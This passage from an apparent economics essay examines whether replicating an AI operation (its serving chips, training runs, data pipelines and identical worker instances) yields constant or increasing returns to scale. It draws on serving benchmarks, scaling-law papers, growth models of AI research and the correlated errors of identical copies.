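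Many instances can use one loaded copy of the weights, but each needs its own share of the chips' time and some working memory for the text it has read and written so far. In Huawei's system, a group of 160 chips generates answers to 96 requests per chip at once, so about 15,000 requests use the same loaded model simultaneously.

By that standard the invented site is nearly empty, with ten chips for every worker. If its chips had spare capacity, the owner could start another 100 workers there and would have little reason to open a second site. The example therefore assumes that the site's model is large enough, and its contracts long enough, to keep all 1,000 chips busy.

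A program called a router then passes each new task to a group of chips that can handle it. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a 128-chip system whose router detects new groups automatically. Adding a group takes little software work, though a router that serves both sites is another shared input.

### Why serving has a smallest efficient unit

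A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It processes the whole input together (prefill), then writes its answer one token at a time (decoding). At each decoding step, the chips have to read weights from memory again. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) analyzes a DeepSeek-style model on 16 chips with 64 requests in progress, and finds that this memory traffic limits decoding more than calculation speed does.

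Serving software therefore handles requests in batches, reading the weights once to write the next token of every answer in the batch. Zuo and colleagues measured the benefit for requests with 4,096-token inputs.

| Requests per chip | Time per step (milliseconds) | Tokens per second for each request | Tokens per second for each chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.9 | 67 | 538 |
| 24 | 24.6 | 41 | 974 |
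| 96 | 49.4 | 20 | 1,943 |

With 12 times as many requests, a step takes 3.3 times as long, so each chip produces 3.6 times as much text in the same time, but each answer appears at less than a third of the speed.

Memory limits batch size. A chip mostly full of weights has little room left for the requests' working memory, and spreading one set of weights over more chips leaves more room on each. This limit matters even more for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for any one token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model the same size as R1. Most of its layers contain 256 blocks of weights called experts and send each token to eight of them, plus one that every token uses. With 64 requests in progress, each of the 256 experts gets two tokens per step on average, so the chips read its weights to process only two tokens. That average rises to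 256 tokens with 8,192 requests, but only a large group of chips has enough memory for that many requests at once.

### How large the unit is

DeepSeek's report gives a "minimum deployment unit" of 32 chips for prefill and 320 for decoding. Each decoding chip holds a single expert. The 256 ordinary experts take up 256 chips, and the other 64 hold the expert that every token uses and extra copies of the busiest ones.

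A few months later DeepSeek was using smaller decoding groups of 144 chips, while prefill groups still had 32. Zuo and colleagues report that each decoding chip produced 1,850 tokens per second, or about 266,000 for the group. A prefill group took in about 129,000 tokens per second.

LMSYS, whose SGLang team develops serving software, tried to match these figures on 96 H100 chips. Its *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that a decoding group of 72 chips generated 22,282 tokens per second for each eight-chip server, 5.2 times as many as the team got from separate groups of 16. The team attributes the gain largely to batches four times the size, which fitted because each chip held fewer weights. The larger group also used newer software methods, so the two setups differed in more than size.

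Output per server seems to rise much less above 72 chips. In a test that simulated one of DeepSeek's speed-ups, the 72-chip group came within 6.6% of the output per server that DeepSeek reported at twice the scale. The comparison is rough because the hardware differed slightly, but it suggests that returns rise steeply up to several dozen chips and then level off.

Prefill benefits less than decoding from a large group of chips. *Scalable Synthesis of distributed LLM workloads through Symbolic Tensor Graphs* (2025) modeled 144 chips as four groups of 36, two of 72 or one of 144, with 2,048 requests in total. Decoding did better in the larger groups, but prefill generally did better in the smaller ones because long inputs already keep the chips busy with calculation and a larger group only adds communication.

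The smallest efficient unit also depends on the design of the model and the chips. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025) describes a model that decodes on 32 chips, a tenth of DeepSeek's original number, by giving different parts of the model to separate sets of chips. Chips with more memory help too. In results NVIDIA published in 2026, eight B200 chips with 180 gigabytes each ran DeepSeek-R1 at 7,364 tokens per second per chip when the order and timing of answers did not matter. A system of 288 closely related GB200 chips ran it at 7,261 per chip. Different companies tuned the two systems, but eight chips were evidently enough for this kind of work.

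However, the best size depends on the workload. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) recommends different layouts for short inputs, long documents and requests that need fast answers. An owner who copies a site built for one kind of task may need to rearrange the copy's chips to use it for another.

### Adding whole units

DeepSeek's traffic gives a rough estimate of the size of a complete unit. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports that in 24 hours the company's system received 608 billion tokens, of which it had already processed and stored 342 billion, and wrote 168 billion. At the rates above, writing that much takes about seven decoding groups running all day, and processing the other 266 billion input tokens takes about 24 prefill groups. A complete unit is therefore one decoding group and roughly three prefill groups, or 240 chips.

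With the same model and traffic, the invented 1,000-chip site would hold four complete units, with 40 chips left over, and generate about 1.07 million tokens per second. An identical second site would bring the total to 2.13 million. The integer problem wastes at most 4% of the chips here, even if the spare chips do nothing. Someone with only 120 chips could not build half a unit and get half the output, because they would have to use smaller groups of chips, each with less room for batches.

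Measurements of real systems nearly match this description. In MLPerf, a set of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons, competing companies run the same models under prescribed conditions. Wccftech's *MLPerf v5.1 AI Inference Benchmark Showdown* gives results for 8, 32 and 64 of AMD's MI355X chips running Llama 2 70B, a fairly small model. Digital Terminal's *AMD Instinct MI355X Achieves Over 1M Tokens/Sec in MLPerf 6.0 AI Benchmark* gives AMD's account of a later round, which covers up to 12 servers. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports a September 2026 result for four racks of 72 chips.

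| Source | Model | Expansion | Output, as a share of exact proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wccftech | Llama 2 70B | 8 to 32 chips | 94% |
| Wccftech | Llama 2 70B | 8 to 64 chips | 87% |
| Digital Terminal | Llama 2 70B | 1 to 11 servers | 93% to 98% |
| Digital Terminal | GPT-OSS-120B | 1 to 12 servers | 92% to 93% |
| NVIDIA | Not named with the scaling figure | 1 to 4 racks | 99% |

These shortfalls are small compared with those a fixed input can cause. The 11 servers produced about 10.2 times as much as one, which is 93% of exact proportionality. Under the square-root rule from the Cobb-Douglas example, they would have produced about 3.3 times as much.

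In the table's worst result, the first 32 chips generated 350,820 tokens per second and the next 32 added 297,428, about 15% less. That loss is larger than the average loss across all 64 chips. The chips themselves are unlikely to be the cause, because AMD's later entry kept 93% of proportional output with 87 chips of the same type. The earlier system probably had a bottleneck that engineers could remove.

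Separate units can be in different countries. Dell and MangoBoost entered a system that ran Llama 2 70B on one set of AMD chips in the United States and two older types in Korea. It reached 141,521 tokens per second within the benchmark's time limits. Because the system mixed chip types, the result cannot show how output grows with identical copies, but it shows that distant sites can share a supply of separable requests.

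### What bends the line

Routing can waste capacity even when every unit works perfectly. Suppose ten units can each finish 100 tasks an hour, but the router sends 15% of all tasks to one of them. That unit falls behind once the total passes about 667 tasks an hour, although the ten together could finish 1,000. In its MLPerf entry, the software company Red Hat studied how requests were spread across copies of a model and adjusted its routing to get steadier growth under load.

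The network matters most inside a unit, where chips holding different experts have to exchange data at every layer. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives a minimum of about 242 microseconds per layer for the network in its example. Over 61 layers that comes to 14.8 milliseconds per token, so no answer can appear faster than about 68 tokens per second, however quickly the chips calculate. Units working on separate tasks exchange much less data, which is a good reason to add a second unit instead of doubling the size of the first.

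Uneven work also makes very large units less attractive. All the chips in a group have to wait for the one with the most tokens to process, and LMSYS found in simulations that the imbalance gets worse as the group grows. DeepSeek reduces the imbalance by copying part of the model. Each prefill chip holds eight experts and a duplicate of one busy expert, and the company updates its choice of duplicates about every ten minutes. These copies raise output because the chips that hold them would otherwise be waiting.

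Sharing storage between sites can slow them down or save them work. A link that is fast enough for one site may slow down several that load their weights together, as in the 43-minute case, but the delay ends once they have started. Stored text has a more lasting effect. DeepSeek's system reused more than half of its input from earlier requests. If the invented operation's two sites check contracts against the same long rulebook but have separate stores, each site has to process the rulebook. A common store would avoid this repetition if the network could deliver the text quickly enough. If the sites work on unrelated documents, keeping separate stores adds no processing.

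These measurements don't show that a second site finishes any particular task sooner. In *There Is No Such Thing as Decreasing Returns to Scale*, Kimball points out that halving the time it takes to make something differs from making twice as many in the same time. If one worker needs an hour to check a contract, the second site lets the owner check more contracts per hour, but each still takes an hour. Putting several instances on one contract might shorten that time, depending on how the work divides.

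An owner can get faster answers by accepting lower total output. NVIDIA's 288-chip system generated 2.71 million tokens per second when it could process requests in any order, but 2.03 million when each answer had to start within two seconds and keep up a minimum pace. vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) describes a similar tradeoff on 24 chips running the model GLM-5.2. The engineers cut the time per token from 40 to 17 milliseconds and chose a layout that did not have the highest total output. A comparison of one site with two is therefore fair only if the speed of each answer is the same in both cases.

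### Compared with hiring

Jones also considers a chip design that a team of scientists must learn before a factory can use it, so a second factory needs a second trained team. In an AI operation, the weight file already contains the learning, so the owner pays for it only once, and a new site has it as soon as its chips have loaded the file.

Suppose a law firm has 100 people who each check ten contracts a day, and it wants to double its output. It has to recruit and train another 100. If the best applicants took the first jobs, as in Makler's example, the new group might manage only nine contracts a day each, and the firm would finish 1,900 instead of 2,000. An AI owner can instead add copies that run on the same weights, so the 200th AI worker should do as well on average as the first, given equally suitable contracts.

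In their essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu describe replication as an advantage that human workers lack. Taken literally, this is too strong, since firms grow by hiring, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that twice the people with twice the capital would make twice as much. But an AI developer can justify spending far more on one model because it can copy the result, whereas a firm cannot pay to educate one person and then put what they learned into a thousand others.

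Loading a model is also much easier to reverse. Zuo and colleagues estimate that a group of chips can switch to any of eight models in about five seconds if the models are all in the shared memory pool. If contract work runs out, the owner can switch the same chips to writing software within seconds, while the law firm still employs 100 contract reviewers.

Hiring has an advantage over copying weights in that a recruit already has a brain, while the owner has to find chips, power and a building to run a copied weight file. The next 1,000 chips may cost more than the last 1,000 or be an older generation. The owner may also have given the model its most suitable tasks first. The second site would then get harder contracts and finish fewer of them, even though its workers are exact copies.

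## Copying the training run and the data pipeline

An exact repeat of a training run produces the same weights. The owner of the AI operation already has those weights and can copy them, so the second run adds nothing to what the operation can do. A larger run may produce a better model, but it is a new production plan, and the replication argument sets no minimum on the improvement.

### Running the same training twice

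Training starts from random weights and presents the data in a random order, both generated from a number called the seed. With the same seed, data, settings, software and type of chip, a second run can repeat every step of the first. *eTracer* (2026), a paper on matching claims with evidence, describes repeated runs whose final weights were identical to the last bit. This required switching off some memory-saving calculation routines.

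A different seed yields different weights, but usually a model of similar ability. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares 50 runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes, and reports highly consistent training apart from a few outliers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of such models drifted apart partway through training, then moved closer together again in larger models but not in the smallest.

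### Output and skill

The replication argument applies to a flow of output, such as tasks per day, because flows from two sites add up. It does not apply to skill, which is a level and does not add up across copies. If a model misreads one contract in ten, two copies of it can check twice as many contracts, but they will still misread one in ten.

Skill also has no natural unit, so doubling it has no fixed meaning. Epoch AI combines many test results into a capabilities index. It describes the index's scale as arbitrary, and set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150. When the index was new, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Going from 145 to 150 was therefore a rise of about 3% on the index and about 100% in time horizon.

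*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains that researchers infer an underlying ability from test results, and that any rescaling that keeps the models in the same order can fit those results equally well. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes measuring ability in bits, a scale with a true zero, so that "twice as much" would be meaningful. Even on that scale, an identical second training run would not change the model's score.

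An owner who values a model's skill for the output it produces can avoid the problem by measuring output. If a better model finishes more tasks on the same chips, the owner can measure the improvement in tasks per day.

### Enlarging a run

Researchers usually judge a training run by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. A loss of 3.75 means that the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 43 equally likely tokens. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, start from a widely used formula for loss, the Chinchilla law:

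L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens the model trains on, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. Researchers fit the other constants to actual runs. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, so an owner with twice the compute (the total number of calculations) could increase both N and D by about 41%, which would lower the loss toward E.

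The formula also shows that data is a separate input. Muennighoff and colleagues note that Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, outperformed the 280-billion-weight Gopher using similar compute because it trained on four times as much data.

### Trading training for serving

In *Train once, deploy many*, Epoch AI derives a production function for an operation that trains and serves a model. The operation's output is f(T, I), where T is the compute used for training and I is the compute used for serving.

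1. For a given model, the essay assumes that output is proportional to serving compute. So f(T, I) = g(T) × I, where g(T) is the output from each unit of serving compute.
2. The owner can save training compute by using more serving compute. Cutting T by a factor of x requires x^c times as much I for the same output, so f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c). The constant c is the rate of exchange between the two.
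3. Since x can be any number, let it equal T. Then f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c), and by the first step this equals g(1) × I × T^c.

Output is therefore proportional to I × T^c. Suppose c is 1 and the owner uses 10^26 calculations for training and another 10^26 for serving. Doubling serving compute alone doubles output. Doubling training compute alone also doubles output, because each unit of serving compute then achieves twice as much. Doubling both quadruples output with only twice the total compute.

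A second training run identical to the first uses another T of compute but leaves T in the formula unchanged, because no model has had more than T of training. Copying the whole operation, including the training run, therefore exactly doubles output, to 2 × I × T^c. To get four times the output, the owner has to spend the extra training compute on one better model that every instance can use. Romer's disk-drive firm did much the same when it spent 20,000 hours on a single design instead of 10,000 hours twice on the same one.

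Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, make a similar argument about a whole economy. They use the replication argument to support constant returns to capital, and research then raises total returns above constant. They use a US estimate that implies an exponent of about 0.32 on research, so doubling research effort would eventually raise productivity by about 25%. Total returns would still be increasing if doubling capital raised output only 1.7-fold.

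### How much the extra training is worth

The size of the gain depends on c. If c is large, serving compute is a poor substitute for training compute, and extra training is worth more. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* sets c to about 1, which simplifies the results of Villalobos and Atkinson's review of several ways to trade one kind of compute for the other. One way is to train a smaller model on more data, which takes more compute in training but less in serving. Another is repeated sampling, in which a model tries a problem many times and a checker picks a correct answer.

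Two later estimates use newer kinds of models. Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026) compares how many tokens models needed to reach the same score on a science test. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses an estimate by Toby Ord for reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers.

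| Evidence | Training compute saved | Extra serving needed | Implied c | Output after doubling T and I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, reinforcement learning only | 10,000-fold | 100-fold | 0.5 | 2.8 times |
| Larger model, less data | 16-fold | 5-fold | 0.6 | 3 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, science test | 10-fold | 14-fold | 1.2 | 4.5 times |
| Repeated sampling, costly checking | 10-fold | 28-fold | 1.45 | 5.5 times |
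| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | 2 | 8 times |

None of these figures is precise. Ruiloba Portilla describes the extra serving as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25-fold, but gives token counts of 1.6 million and 111,300, a ratio of about 14. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute, since larger models usually need more calculations per token. Ord read his estimate off published charts that have no numbers on their compute axes, and Epoch AI considers the data limited.

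The exchange rate also varies between tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two models that OpenAI released together, one with nine times the training compute of the other. On a scientific programming test, the larger model's score rose about five times as much for each extra token. On another test, the smaller model gained more.

If c is 1, an owner gets the most from a given amount of compute by dividing it equally between training and serving. Epoch AI gives the example of a developer that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for serving. The developer could get the same performance from 10 units of each, about a fifth of the total. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) optimizes model size, training data and the number of attempts at each problem together. It finds that repeated attempts favor smaller models trained on more data than the Chinchilla law recommends.

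### Where the trade stops

Epoch AI points out that the trade between training and serving usually works over only a few orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla found, for example, that test scores stopped rising once a model had used a certain number of tokens. An owner therefore cannot make up for very little training with unlimited serving.

Returns can still increase under this limit if training and serving compute grow together. Suppose c is 1 and the trade works as long as training compute is between 0.1 and 10 times serving compute. An owner starts with one unit of each and finishes 1,000 tasks.

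- Ten units of serving compute raise output to 10,000 tasks.
- The owner then trades, using ten units of training compute and one of serving for the same 10,000 tasks.
- Going back up to ten units of serving compute raises output to 100,000.

Both inputs have grown tenfold and output has grown a hundredfold, without the ratio between the two inputs ever leaving its permitted range.

The owner could not repeat this forever, because each round cuts the serving compute per task by a factor of ten. If generating a token took a trillion calculations at the start, 12 rounds would reduce that to one, which Epoch AI regards as roughly the minimum for producing an original token. So extra training must eventually stop helping with any given task. After that, output is only proportional to serving compute, and returns to scale fall back to constant.

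T also leaves out an input, the training data, because it counts only calculations. A developer that doubles its training compute may not be able to get more data of the same quality.

### Stored data and live data

One of the data pipeline's two parts is a stored dataset, such as a collection of web pages. Like the weight file, it is nonrival and easy to copy, but a copy adds no information because it contains the same documents.

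The other part is live data, which keeps coming from users who correct the model's answers, people the developer pays to label examples, and instruments that measure the physical world. Copying the software that collects this data does not copy these sources.

Suppose lawyers correct 50 of the 1,000 contracts that the invented site checks each day. A second site with its own customers and lawyers would add another 50 corrections a day. If the two sites shared the original lawyers, who had time for only 50 corrections, the second site would add none, because the lawyers' time is rival. Recorded corrections are nonrival, so if each site has its own lawyers, both sites can learn from all 100.

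The new sources also have to cover material that the existing ones don't. If the second group of lawyers corrected the same contracts as the first, they would catch some of the first group's mistakes but teach the model little else.

Models can also produce training data. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* describes developers using extra serving compute to get better results on a task, then training a model on those results. The supply of this data grows with the number of chips, and producing it is getting cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one set of tests falls about 73-fold a year. But a model cannot generate facts that have to be observed in the outside world, such as what a customer decided yesterday.

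Chips are easier to add than text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that web text grows 3% a year, while pre-training compute grows fourfold a year. At those rates, text doubles in about 23 years and compute doubles in six months. Several research groups have therefore studied what extra compute can do when the amount of data is fixed.

### Reading the same data again

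The simplest use of extra compute is to train on the same data repeatedly. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to about 9 billion weights, on up to 900 billion tokens including repeats. One of their largest models, trained on four passes over 44 billion tokens, had a loss only 0.5% higher than a model trained on a single pass over 178 billion.

They summarized the results in a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text. If U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, then

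effective data = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

| Passes over the data | Worth this many times the original data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | 16 |

Training on a second copy of the dataset helps a model almost as much as training on the same amount of new text, because the model learns only part of what the data contains on its first pass. The sixteenth pass adds only about 38% as much as new text would, and no number of passes helps more than a single pass over a dataset 16 times as large.

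Even this ceiling overstates what the methods of the time could achieve, because the formula does not account for overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training data at the expense of its predictions on new text. In some runs with many passes over the data, such as 44, overfitting eventually made the loss rise.

### Training several models on the same data

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of web text. They first repeated the data and enlarged the model until further increases made the loss worse. They then used much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorization by pulling weights toward zero. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual strength. With stronger weight decay, the loss kept falling as models grew.

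The third approach was an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. The models had the same data, size and settings but different random seeds.

| Method | Best loss, or estimated limit | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated data and larger models | 3.75 | 43 |
| The same with stronger weight decay | 3.43 | 31 |
| Ensembles of 300-million-weight models | 3.27 | 26 |
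| Ensembles of ever larger models | 3.17 | 24 |

A developer using the first method would need about 5.2 times as much data to reach 3.17. The 3.17 figure is a limit extrapolated to infinitely many models of infinite size, but an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion weights each already matched the effect of 3.75 times the data.

An ensemble of exact copies would be no better than one model, because averaging identical predictions gives the same prediction. Models trained with different seeds make somewhat different errors, which partly cancel out when averaged, and each may pick up patterns that the others miss. In the experiments, the gap to the limit was roughly inversely proportional to the number of members. Two members closed about half of the gap, and ten would close about 90%.

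The same pattern appeared in an experiment on mathematics. Kim and colleagues further trained an existing model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text and measured average accuracy on three tests. A single model scored 35.8%, and ensembles of two, four and eight scored 38.8%, 40.4% and 40.6%. Going from four models to eight added only 0.2 points. Even so, the ensemble of eight did better than a single model trained on 73 billion tokens with standard settings, which scored 39.2%.

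An ensemble raises skill but lowers output, because every member has to work on every answer. If the owner of the invented site replaced its model with an ensemble of two, the same chips would finish about half as many tasks. Kim and colleagues avoided most of this loss by using an ensemble of eight to generate text, then training a single small model on that text and the original data. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and took an eighth as much compute to run.

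### Better methods, same data

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, got more from a fixed dataset by adding training on text with random tokens hidden, which they estimated was worth about 1.3 times as much data. They also found that a shortage of data hurts large models more than small ones, whereas under the Chinchilla law the loss of performance would be the same at every size. A developer that enlarges its model without adding data will therefore gain less than the law implies.

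Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, worked out the best way to divide compute among larger models, more passes over the data and more ensemble members. With 100 million tokens, an earlier method reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at about 10^19 calculations, and its loss rose with more compute. The new method reached 3.27 with the same 10^19 calculations and less than 3.20 with ten times as many.

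As compute increased, the best model size and number of passes leveled off, and most of the extra compute went into training more members. A developer with plenty of chips and a fixed dataset should therefore repeat its training run many times, changing only the seed. But the gain from adding members has an upper limit. In the formula Baron and colleagues fitted, M members achieve a fraction (1 − 1/M)^μ of the largest possible gain, where μ is a constant they expected to be near 1. In the Cobb-Douglas example, by contrast, extra capital adds less and less, but output grows without limit.

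*q0* (2026) describes combining versions of a model saved at different points in one training run, so members do not need separate full runs.

Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that far more passes can be useful than earlier work suggested. A model with 1.5 billion weights normally stopped improving after 8 passes over a billion tokens. Updating the weights after smaller batches of text raised this to 20 passes, and other changes, including regrouping the documents before each pass, raised it to 32. The best loss was still lower with 3 billion different tokens than with 1 billion, and with a fixed amount of data, adding chips or time eventually stopped improving the result.

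These experiments are small, and even the largest of Min's datasets is far smaller than the trillions of tokens that developers use to train leading models. As an illustration, Min extrapolated to a model with 70 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens. Training it to near the lowest possible loss would take about 214 passes over the data, or 22.6 years on 6,144 chips.

A second set of chips would not halve that time. Each update to the weights depends on the one before, so the updates cannot run side by side, as contracts at two sites can. The owner could use larger batches, processing more text in each update, but in Min's experiments large batches eventually led to worse models, and with enough time 16 chips produced a better model than 64. The other option is to split each update across more chips. In a simulation for the 1.5-billion-weight model, eight times as many chips made training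 only 2.7 times as fast.

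## Copying the workforce: identical instances on separate and shared problems

The owner of the invented operation could send the second site the same 1,000 contracts as the first, so that two workers check each one. The value of the second check depends on whether both workers misread the same contracts. Suppose each worker misreads one contract in ten, and any two who misread the same contract make the same mistake. If their mistakes are independent, they both misread about 10 of the 1,000 contracts and disagree on about 180 others, which a lawyer can settle. If the second worker always repeats the first one's answer, they misread the same 100 contracts and never disagree, so the second check catches no mistakes.

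### Making the same discovery twice

David Romer similarly argues in his textbook *Advanced Macroeconomics* that if a second laboratory is identical to the first and follows the same lines of inquiry, it makes the same discoveries, and knowledge grows no faster. Parker (2019) explains in *Theories of Endogenous Growth*, a guide to the textbook, that the usual replication argument therefore does not apply to the production of knowledge. Returns to scale in research could be decreasing because of duplication, or increasing, for example because researchers learn from each other or because a laboratory pays some of its setup costs only once.

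The second laboratory does exactly what the first one does, so the copying works. The replication argument fails at its third step, which adds the two outputs together. Outputs add when the laboratories check separate contracts, but not when they prove the same theorem, because the second proof doesn't establish another theorem. Unsolved questions can also be treated as an input, one that copying the laboratory does not double because both laboratories draw on the same stock.

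In *There Is No Such Thing as Decreasing Returns to Scale*, Kimball answers a reader who asked whether putting more programmers on a software project shows decreasing returns. He replies that the replication argument applies only to producing identical items, and a firm needs only one copy of a program's code, so a second team writing the same program would add nothing. But if the firm wants many different computer games and values them about equally, ten times the input should produce ten games in the time it now takes to make one.

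A second AI workforce can double research output if it has other questions to work on that are as valuable and tractable as the first workforce's. This condition is easy to meet in mathematics, which has thousands of open problems, but an owner who needs the answer to one particular question cannot meet it.

### Research effort in growth models

Growth economists usually allow for duplication by adding an exponent. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu write the rate at which an AI company improves its algorithms as

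dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the computing power for experiments, L is cognitive labor and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. F has constant returns to scale, so doubling both K and L doubles F. The exponent λ is at most one, and Whitfill and Wu call it a "parallelization penalty". If λ is below one, doubling the research inputs produces less than twice the progress. Economists also call this the stepping-on-toes effect.

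| λ | Progress with twice the inputs | Progress with ten times the inputs | Inputs needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 1.68 times | 5.6 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 3.2 times | 4 times |

These figures assume that the company doubles its computing power for experiments as well as its researchers. If it only starts more AI instances, they have to share the existing computing power for experiments, and F itself less than doubles. With the Cobb-Douglas form and equal exponents of 0.5, doubling the labor multiplies F by 1.41. If λ is also 0.5, progress rises by only about 19%.

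How much a lack of experiments matters depends on how well careful thought can replace them. Whitfill and Wu estimated this from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Labor appeared to be a good substitute for K when they measured K as computing power, but no substitute when they measured it as the number of experiments a company could run on models close in size to its leading ones. They could not determine which version was right.

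If labor is a good substitute, λ also affects whether AI research can speed itself up. In the model, the number of AI researchers a company can run grows in proportion to A. Eventually F does too, so progress is proportional to A^(φ+λ) and accelerates without limit if φ + λ is greater than one. With φ at 0.4, for instance, progress accelerates this way if λ is 0.75 but not if it is 0.5.

### Why λ is hard to estimate

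Whitfill and Wu do not estimate λ themselves. They rely on earlier studies of several fields for the sum φ + λ, and they call that evidence imperfect and mixed.

Part of the difficulty follows from the equation. If A grows at a constant rate, (1 − φ) times that rate must equal λ times the growth rate of research effort. If research effort grows 4% a year and A grows 1% a year, for example, λ/(1 − φ) is 0.25, but many pairs of values give that ratio. With λ = 1 and φ = −3, researchers never duplicate each other's work but find each new discovery much harder than the last. With λ = 0.5 and φ = −1, there is more duplication and difficulty rises more slowly. A permanent doubling of research effort eventually raises A by 19% in both cases, but in the first year it doubles progress in the first case and multiplies it by 1.41 in the second. The exponent of 0.32 that Erdil and Besiroglu took from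 US data is a ratio of this kind, so it does not determine λ.

To separate the two exponents, an economist would need to compare different amounts of research that started from the same knowledge. Such comparisons are rare, and they can mislead because companies and governments tend to spend more on fields that look promising, and those fields may advance faster for reasons other than the extra researchers.

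A value of λ estimated from human researchers may also not apply to AI instances, because part of the duplication among humans comes from a lack of coordination. In Gabrovski's model of innovation, firms choose projects separately, so several may choose the same one, which can waste considerable resources.

Suppose that 100 workers each pick one of 100 equally promising problems at random. On average they cover about 63 of the problems, because some workers pick the same one. Another 100 workers choosing in the same way raise the total to about 87, an increase of 37%, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.45. If there are 1,000 problems, the second 100 workers raise the total from about 95 to 181, and λ is about 0.93. λ therefore depends on the number of good problems per worker, and it can fall as the workforce grows.

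An owner who controls all the instances can avoid this kind of duplication by giving each one a different problem. That would make λ higher for AI than for separate human firms. But instances that run on the same weights are more likely than a group of people to favor the same problem and try the same approach. Without assigned problems, they might do worse than workers who choose at random, which would lower λ. Historical data can't show which effect is larger, because no past workforce consisted of exact copies.

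### How many estimates a group of copies is worth

When several instances answer the same question with a number, such as how much a company would owe under a disputed contract, the owner can average their answers. As in an ensemble, averaging helps only to the extent that the instances make different errors.

Let v be the variance of each estimate's error, which measures the error's typical size, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two instances. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they are always the same.

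1. The errors of n instances add up to a total whose variance is nv + n(n − 1)ρv. The first term comes from the individual errors and the second from their correlation.
2. The average is the total divided by n, so its variance is the total's variance divided by n², which equals (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).
3. The average of m independent estimates has a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that would be just as accurate:

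m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Instances | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.33 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 1.60 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 6.4 | 1.88 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 | 1.11 |
| 200 | 9.6 | 1.99 | 1.11 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |

With a correlation of 0.5, sixteen instances are worth about 1.9 independent estimates, and no number of instances is worth more than 2. Half of the variance comes from an error that all the instances share, such as a misunderstanding of a legal term, and averaging removes only the other half. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the second site's 100 workers would raise the effective number of estimates by just 4%.

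Correlation also affects majority votes. If 101 voters are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all vote the same way, the majority is right 60% of the time. But independence does not help on questions that most voters get wrong. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of 101 independent voters is right only about 2% of the time.

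Models from one developer seem to resemble each other. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, analyzed 57,477 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people judge pairs of AI answers. People declared a tie in 34.9% of comparisons between models of the same family and in 28.8% of comparisons between models of different families. Two different answers can be equally good, so a tie is only a rough sign of similarity, and these figures do not give a value for ρ.

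### Teams of identical and different instances

In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured what extra instances add when a team works on one question at a time. They used three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, in teams of 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 instances. The teams answered seven sets of questions on subjects such as arithmetic, logic, medicine and common sense. In some teams the instances answered separately and then voted, and in others they debated for four rounds before voting.

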